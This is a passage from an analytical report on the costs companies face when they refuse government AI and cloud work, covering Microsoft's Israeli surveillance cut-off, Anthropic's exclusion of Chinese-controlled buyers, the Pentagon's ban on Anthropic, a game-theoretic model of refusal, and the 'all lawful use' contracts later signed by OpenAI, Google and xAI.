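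Because of the refusal, Microsoft may have lost other Israeli defence work that broke none of its rules. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (May 2026) cites estimates that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google in the preceding months, leaving Microsoft mainly with desktop software. The ministry was due to renew its contract at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

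If the units left because they no longer trusted Microsoft, the lost business was an imposed cost. But the state had also been urging public bodies to move to Amazon and Google since 2021, when the two companies won Nimbus, Israel's main government cloud tender. The defence ministry had been slow to comply. The dispute with Microsoft probably hastened a move that was already due, so it cost Microsoft less than the full value of the business that moved.

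Microsoft also faced risks if it did nothing. Because the servers were in Europe, the surveillance exposed it to European privacy law, and Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reports that Microsoft's leaders feared large lawsuits and fines. Sixty investors had asked for a report on human rights. Employees had disrupted company events, and protesters had broken into Smith's office. An estimate of what Microsoft would have earned by letting the surveillance continue should account for a potential fine, even though its size is unknown. Once it is included, the net cost of refusing may well have been negative.

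The cut-off was narrow from the start and was still in force in 2026. Microsoft continues to sell the ministry software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. Its review later widened to other units, and the head of Microsoft Israel and several managers left. Globes reported that Microsoft France would temporarily run the Israeli office, but company sources denied this to Ynet.

Refusals may also hurt other suppliers. Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may avoid relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Buyers can also protect themselves in the contract. Globes reports that people in the industry believe Amazon and Google accepted terms that make it hard for them to end their Israeli agreements unilaterally. If so, Israel obtained something close to the guarantee the White House demanded years later in its June 2026 memorandum,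 that a vendor cannot withdraw a system on which security forces depend.

### Anthropic and Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could reach Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, ended that access. The new rule bars any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported country. A Singapore company that is 60 percent owned by a Beijing company would lose access, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule might affect.

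Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also acknowledged a commercial motive. A competitor can train its own model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, so some of the customers Anthropic turned away might have used Claude to build a cheaper rival.

The company has given two figures for the cost. In September 2025, an executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" (Semafor, *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms*, 2025). By February 2026, Amodei had raised this to "several hundred million" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Neither of them said what period the figure covered or how the company calculated it.

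The increase may not be an exaggeration. Anthropic's run rate rose from a little over $5 billion in August 2025 to about $14 billion in February 2026. If the excluded customers would have accounted for 4 percent of sales throughout, the yearly loss would have grown from $200 million to $560 million even though the rule stayed the same. The refusal would then cost more as Anthropic grows, whereas the Pentagon agreement had a fixed ceiling.

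Anthropic was the first US AI company to restrict sales based on Chinese ownership. Semafor described it more broadly as the first to limit sales to China, but OpenAI's products were also unavailable there. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that this had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own models. The companies The Decoder listed all have their own models, so they could use those instead of Claude, though they may be weaker for programming.

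The rule suited American defence officials who wanted to keep advanced AI from China's armed forces. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon itself had designated some of the excluded companies as Chinese military companies. But the rule gave Anthropic no lasting protection, since the ban came less than six months later.

### What varied between the cases

Four cases cannot show how often a company that refuses government work suffers for it. These four are included because they became famous, and a company that quietly declines to bid leaves no record. The cases also differ from one another in several ways at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one difference. They can still rule out some simple explanations of why Anthropic's refusal in 2026 was punished so heavily.

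| | Google, 2018 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, 2020 | Microsoft, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer refused | The Pentagon | US police | An Israeli intelligence unit | Chinese-controlled companies |
| Buyer's power to punish | Large, but unused | Small, since thousands of agencies buy separately | Limited to Israeli business | Almost none |
| Revenue at stake | Under 0.2% a year for Maven | Probably tiny | Unknown, probably tiny | About 4%, if $200 million a year |
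| Replacement | Palantir | Clearview and other specialists | Probably Amazon or Google | Chinese models |
| Did peers refuse too? | No | Yes, within days | No | In part |
| Who pushed for it | Staff | Public protest, then management | Journalists, staff and investors | Management |

The revenue a developer gives up by refusing is a poor guide to the penalty it will face. Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies was the most expensive of these refusals relative to the company's size, and it brought no penalty. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most 0.7 percent of Anthropic's February 2026 run rate, but refusing the department's terms led to a ban that could have cost the company a fifth of its revenue.

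The buyer's legal power matters more, but it isn't sufficient either. A police department cannot stop other departments from buying Amazon's services, and Israel cannot forbid American companies to deal with Microsoft, but the Pentagon can restrict thousands of contractors' dealings with a supplier. It already had that power in 2018, because Congress had passed the law behind the Section 3252 designation in 2010. Trump was president then too, and he attacked Google in public but was satisfied after one meeting.

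One difference is that Google finished its contract and gave up the work, which left the Pentagon free to run Maven as it liked, while Anthropic asked the department to keep using Claude under two restrictions. An official who believes that no vendor should limit a lawful operation would find Anthropic's request more offensive than Google's departure. But Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, so Hegseth could have ended the relationship much as Google's had ended. His decision not to do so suggests that the severity of the response depended heavily on the officials in charge.

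The Pentagon also depended on Claude far more than it had on Google. In 2018 Maven was a young programme and Google's part in it was small. By 2026 Claude was in wide use on classified networks, and replacing most of it took more than three months. Being hard to replace gives a developer bargaining power but also gives the buyer a reason to fear the next refusal. Unit 8200 could move its data within weeks, so it had less reason to fight Microsoft's decision, which probably also did less to stop the surveillance.

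A joint refusal seems safer for each company, since the buyer has no obvious company to punish. The events of June 2020 fit this idea but hardly test it, because police departments could not have done much to any of the three companies. The joint refusal also failed to keep the technology from the police, who had other suppliers. The largest models have fewer developers, and if all of them had refused, the Pentagon would have faced a harder choice in 2026 than it did once OpenAI agreed to a deal.

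Staff had the most influence at Google in 2018, when thousands of them objected to Project Maven, a contract that was tiny for the company. Their success depended on managers who thought losing employees would hurt the company more than losing the contract. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees' leverage appeared limited by May 2026, when hundreds of them signed a letter against a new Pentagon contract. At Anthropic, the chief executive himself refused. Outside shareholders have little power over such decisions, so the restrictions depend on a few people continuing to want them.

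## Whether the costs discourage later refusals

OpenAI, Google and xAI were negotiating with the Pentagon while it threatened and then banned Anthropic. If the ban persuaded any of them to drop a restriction they would otherwise have kept, the ban affected far more military work than Anthropic's contract covered. A simple model shows when a punishment should have that effect, and rivals' 2026 agreements allow a rough test.

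### A model of the decision

A developer has to choose between signing an "all lawful uses" term and keeping a use restriction. It refuses to sign if

v + g > c + qP.

Here v is the most the company would pay to keep the restriction, and g is the value of the customers and staff it gains by refusing. The forgone cost, c, is the value of the contract it loses. The imposed cost, P, is the size of the government's punishment if there is one, and q is the chance of that punishment. The figures below are illustrative, in millions of dollars.

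| Situation | c | g | q | P | v must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has punished nobody yet | 100 | 150 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 150 |
| It has made an example of one company | 100 | 150 | 0.6 | 2,000 | 1,150 |
| Courts have since cut the penalty | 100 | 150 | 0.6 | 300 | 130 |

In the first row, refusing costs the company a contract worth 100, plus a one-in-ten chance of a punishment that would cost 2,000, or 200 on average. The company gains 150 from new customers, so it refuses only if the restriction is worth more than 150 to it. After the government punishes one company to deter others, the chance of punishment rises to six in ten and the threshold rises to 1,150, which few companies would pay to keep a contract clause.

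In the last row, the threshold is slightly lower than at the start because punishment, though still likely, has become too mild to matter much. With these numbers, any penalty below about 333 leaves the next company freer to refuse than it was before the government punished anyone.

A company would not know in advance what penalty the courts would allow. If it thought 300 and 2,000 equally likely, the threshold would be 640. The two courts that heard Anthropic's cases disagreed, so a company could reasonably be this unsure. Averages also understate the danger to a young company, which could run out of money before a judge intervened. The next company to refuse might also gain fewer customers than Anthropic, which benefited from OpenAI announcing its own deal on the day of the ban. If g were zero, the threshold in the last row would be 280.

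A developer that loses its Pentagon contract also loses access to military information and influence over the department's AI strategy. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained by suing the government. Under the 2025 agreements, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could receive military test data and briefings on the Pentagon's missions and its plans for AI. In return, they advised the department on its AI strategy. A developer that worries about how the military uses AI may miss this influence more than the money.

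### Why refusing together is cheaper

Suppose there is a second developer. If both refuse, the Pentagon cannot replace them, so it is less likely to punish either (q = 0.1) and may buy some of what it wanted despite the restriction (c = 50). Each company also attracts fewer new customers (g = 50), because no rival has annoyed its own users by signing. Refusing together then costs each company 50 + 200 − 50 = 200, compared with 1,150 for refusing alone.

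If both companies value the restriction at 500, each one's gain or loss compared with signing is as follows.

| | The other refuses | The other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +300 | −650 |
| Sign | 0 | 0 |

Both companies would be better off if both refused than if both signed. But refusing gains a company 300 if the other also refuses and loses it 650 if the other signs, so refusing makes sense only if the company thinks the other is at least about 68 percent likely to refuse (300 × 0.68 roughly equals 650 × 0.32). Two companies with the same principles could therefore both sign because each doubted that the other would refuse.

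Joint refusal is harder to sustain if the company that signs also takes over the excluded company's business. If that business is worth 400, signing pays better than refusing even when the other company is certain to refuse, so a promise that both will refuse is hard to believe.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can lead developers to invest less in safety than they would all prefer. They thought developers were more likely to cooperate if they trusted one another, if cooperation brought large shared benefits, and if they would all suffer badly without it. Cooperation was also more likely if a company that cooperated alone would lose little and its rivals would gain little by not cooperating. Although they were writing about competition between developers rather than a customer that punishes one of them,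 the ban greatly increased what a lone refuser could lose, and the Pentagon's search for a replacement increased what a rival could gain.

When OpenAI announced its deal, it wrote that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. This would have reduced OpenAI's gain as the rival. Equal terms are also legally safer than an agreement between competitors to turn down a customer, which could break antitrust law.

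#### Making an example of one supplier

Economists have long studied why someone would accept a loss to punish one opponent in front of others. In the "chain store paradox", which Reinhard Selten described in 1978, a chain has shops in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. A price war costs the chain more than sharing a town, so it has no reason to fight in the last town, where there are no later competitors to deter. Since the chain will share the last town whatever happens, it has no reason to fight in the nineteenth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Yet real companies do fight. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed why. If competitors even slightly suspect that the chain enjoys fighting, fighting early can be profitable because it keeps later competitors unsure whether the chain will fight them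 too.

The ban on Anthropic fits this pattern. The Pentagon gave up the only leading model on its classified systems, which was a lot to give up to settle one contract, but it was negotiating with three other developers at the time. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), published eight days before the ban, reported a remark that the fight was a useful way to "set the tone" for those talks. The article doesn't make clear who said this, though the Pentagon's side had the most obvious reason to think so.

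What other companies learned from Anthropic's exclusion depends on why they think Hegseth ordered it. If he excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, as the D.C. Circuit majority held, every company that refuses the term should expect trouble. If he was punishing public criticism, as Judge Lin held, a company might conclude that it can refuse safely if it does so quietly.

### What the other developers signed

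xAI was the first to accept the Pentagon's standard for classified work. A senior administration official told Axios by 19 February that one developer was content with "all lawful use" at any level of classification, and another source identified it as xAI. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) confirmed a signed agreement on 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum.

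| Developer | Date in 2026 | Permitted use | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Confirmed 23 February | "All lawful use" | None published |
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended by 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | Domestic surveillance, some autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions; OpenAI runs its own safeguards |
| Google | Reported 28 April | "Any lawful government purpose" | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight; Google has no veto |
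| Eight companies, including these three | Announced 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | Contract terms unpublished |

On 23 February, sources told Axios that OpenAI was "not close" to a deal and that the Pentagon had revived the talks "with a new sense of urgency". OpenAI reached a deal four days later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the agreement "definitely rushed", The Intercept reported.

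Google took two months longer to sign its deal with the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that news of the deal came out hours after more than 560 Google employees published a letter of protest. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described the terms as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

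On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list makes the industry look more united than it is. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026)). So the number that gave up a restriction they wanted to keep must be well below eight.

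By the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic had been discussing a deployment on the same platform when the dispute began.

### Whether the limits bind

OpenAI published part of its Pentagon contract, so outsiders can examine some of the contract's limits. The weapons clause forbids the Pentagon from letting the model independently control autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic had asked for a restriction that did not depend on the Pentagon's own policy.

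OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot weaken it. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence on testing cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance laws appear with the years Congress passed them, but that is how people identify those laws, and it doesn't exclude later amendments.

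The Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use* makes a similar objection. It quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying the company intended "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of signing, and replies that contract law does not usually work that way. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Jeremy Howard and the contract law specialist Luke Versweyveld also thought the question open enough to need a separate legal analysis. The question matters in practice because in June the White House ordered Hegseth to update the directive.

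#### The surveillance amendment

The limit on surveillance became stronger after the deal. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts shared Anthropic's concern about the government's freedom to buy data on Americans. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar.

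By 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon had added to their agreement a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including by using purchased personal data. The Pentagon confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

The amendment appears to forbid something that the law allows. Its new clause explicitly mentions purchased data, which would have little purpose if the clause only restated the law. A government lawyer could still argue that the clause adds nothing, because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws." If it does go beyond the law, the Pentagon accepted a use restriction from OpenAI within three days of banning Anthropic, which had sought a restriction on the same subject.

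The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a different gap, because an analyst could collect information about Americans while looking for something else. Warren asked Hegseth whether the new contracts allow such incidental surveillance. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all". He was not neutral, since Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded, but his doubt was reasonable while most of the contract remained secret.

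#### Technical control

OpenAI has one protection that Anthropic lacked. It runs its models on its own cloud service, with filters it can update, and says this lets it check independently that the Pentagon keeps to the limits. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not cover. Keeping the model in the cloud makes some uses harder, but it could still choose a target for a weapon that steers itself.

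OpenAI also lists its security-cleared engineers among the safeguards. Under the contract papers that The Intercept obtained, these engineers also help government staff set up and use the system, including in "warfighting support settings". An engineer whose main task is to make the product useful to a military command may find it awkward to report that command for misusing it.

The same papers include a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released papers for xAI and Google have no such section. Their contracts could still include one, because only OpenAI's papers covered a deployment on classified networks.

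A disputed document suggests how much control the Pentagon wanted. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number as the disputed document. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract, then told the reporters to disregard that answer. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

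Whether or not OpenAI's account is right, it doesn't show the company giving in because of what happened to Anthropic. If the account is right, OpenAI refused a Pentagon demand in private and still got its contract. If it is wrong, then three weeks before the ban OpenAI accepted a demand that weakened its technical safeguards.

#### Google's wording

Google's limits look weaker. According to The Information, as summarised in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, under the contract the model "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. That wording is softer than "will not", and the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

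Even if a clause is binding, a developer still needs a way to enforce it. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. But ending the contract would put little pressure on the government, which has several other suppliers, and in its June memorandum the White House tells agencies to prevent suppliers from cutting them off.

### "Any lawful use" across the government

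Hegseth's January memorandum gave Pentagon officials until about 8 July to put the term into every contract for AI services. The General Services Administration (GSA) tried something similar for civilian agencies but met organised resistance. Its March draft included a licence for any lawful purpose, which the agency backed away from in June. According to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, the draft would also have given the government ownership of any custom changes to the AI system.

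Crowell & Moring reported that the June redraft also required the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause, and that it capped what the contractor would owe for removing its system.

On 1 October the GSA issued the clause as a "deviation", which lets the agency use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the clause would take effect on 19 October and included changes some industry groups had requested.

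The contractors' success fits the two-company model. Many of them objected at once through a public comment process, so the government had no single company to punish, and none of them had to trust a rival to hold out. They objected as much to a draft rule for websites and office work as to limits on military operations, which probably made it easier for officials to give way.

The GSA is also doing business with Anthropic again despite the company's restrictions. It had suspended Claude and announced that it stood with the president. Eight months later, on 27 October, it expanded its agreement with Anthropic, giving agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A developer deciding today whether to refuse the Pentagon could reasonably expect to lose the military's business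 for a long time but civilian agencies' business for a much shorter time.

### Evidence that the ban frightened others

The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking out, and the government did not dispute this. But the legal test is how a person "of ordinary firmness" would react, so the court did not have to identify anyone who had actually kept quiet. The finding is also about speech, and a company could stop criticising the Pentagon but still refuse its contract terms.

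Lin also relied on briefs, including one in which 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. In another, trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, argues that the safeguards Congress wrote into procurement law protect nobody if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a finding of supply chain risk. It says technology companies would then "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

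This predicts a different response from the one the Pentagon wanted. A company that fears a dispute over its restrictions can accept every term, or it can keep its restrictions and avoid military customers. The second choice would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. There is little sign of it among the largest companies, since the Pentagon announced its eight new agreements nine days after the associations filed their brief. Smaller companies with less to gain from military work may have stayed away, but they can't be counted if they never bid.

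The people who filed the two briefs wanted Anthropic to win, so they had reason to stress the danger. The filings also show that the ban did not silence everyone. An association gives its members some protection, because officials cannot easily tell which company wanted to object.

### The choice facing Anthropic's replacement

Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. That warning applies most obviously to OpenAI, which may even be at greater risk than Anthropic was under the majority's broad reading of Section 4713. Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. OpenAI runs filters on its own cloud and can change them during the contract, so it is better able to "deny" the Pentagon a function, in the majority's sense of the word. Google reduced its own risk by agreeing to adjust its filters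 on request.

Yet Hegseth has not designated OpenAI. Either he finds its limits acceptable or he trusts the company more. Both reasons depend on his judgement, so neither gives OpenAI much security. A supplier in that position has an incentive to avoid disputes over borderline uses, even if its contract would support its position. In practice, deterrence would probably lead companies to keep their written restrictions but rarely invoke them, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

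### Rivals had moved before the ban

OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their policies between January 2024 and February 2025, before Anthropic was punished, so the order of events doesn't support the idea that the punishment made companies give in and sign the 2026 agreements. Axios reported that by mid-February 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were already running on unclassified military systems with their ordinary safeguards lifted. A source told Axios that "all lawful use" hardly mattered for such work, which consisted of tasks like making slides.

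xAI seems to have had no restriction that it wanted to keep. Its founder, Elon Musk, had mocked rivals as "woke" for their approach to safety. In the model, its v was close to zero, so it would have signed whatever happened to Anthropic.

If the threat to Anthropic deterred any company, it was most likely OpenAI, which went from "not close" to a signed deal during the four days in which Hegseth made the threat and carried it out. But the Pentagon also urgently needed another model for classified work, which gave OpenAI a chance to win more of the business and more leverage to ask for limits. Within days, OpenAI went back and asked for a ban on tracking Americans through purchased data, which a frightened company would probably not have done. It also told the government, and said publicly, that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

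Google's case is harder to interpret. Before the ban, the New York Times had reported that Google was close to a deal, though a defence official disputed that it was closer than OpenAI. Google signed later than OpenAI and apparently got weaker limits. Fear might explain this, but so might the Pentagon's stronger position, since it had two other suppliers by April. Google may also have cared less about the limits.

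Google did turn down one piece of military work around the time of the ban. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI limited its role in the contest to translating spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection. No public report describes a penalty for either company. Like Google's departure from Project Maven, these refusals left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers, which may be why they caused so little trouble.

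Anthropic kept both restrictions through the ban, the designation and the loss of its appeal. This shows that it valued them highly, but it is weaker evidence about deterrence than it seems, because by March Anthropic had already suffered most of the punishment, and signing would not necessarily have undone it. The threat is more effective against a company that has not yet been punished and still has something to lose.

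### Employees

Staff at rival companies remained willing to object. Thirty-eight signed the court brief, more than 560 at Google signed the letter, and Brown and Turner criticised their own employers' contracts by name. However, the ban was aimed at companies, so employees could object without losing a federal contract themselves.

These protests had mixed results. OpenAI changed its surveillance clause within days of the criticism, but outside critics and the boycott of ChatGPT were also pressing for a change. Google's deal became public on the day of the employees' letter, so the letter probably came too late to influence it. In the model, staff affect the decision through g, because a company that fears losing good engineers gains more by refusing. For Google in April, g was evidently too small or the staff pressure came too late.

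### The next refusal

In her letter to Hegseth, Warren requested the evidence that would best show whether companies accepted the Pentagon's terms out of fear or because they agreed with them. She asked for the full text of the eight contracts and the changes each company had proposed. She also asked whether any of these companies got terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic, and whether other companies had negotiated and failed to agree. If a company had a firm restriction in its drafts before 27 February and removed it soon afterwards, although the Pentagon's offer had not changed, that would be good evidence of deterrence.

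Warren also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard. The deals have at least weakened the position of any developer that refuses next. Michael told reporters that by September about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including everything on Palantir's Maven system (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster.

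Michael had an incentive to praise the replacements. An unnamed official at the same conference was less impressed, saying that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the gap more on missing features, such as the ability to build agents, than on the models themselves.

Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, it has less reason to fear any one company's refusal, and so less need to punish that company. Punishment would also be less disruptive, because the department could remove one model and keep using the others. Another ban could therefore become more or less likely, but a single developer now has much less power to make the Pentagon accept a restriction.
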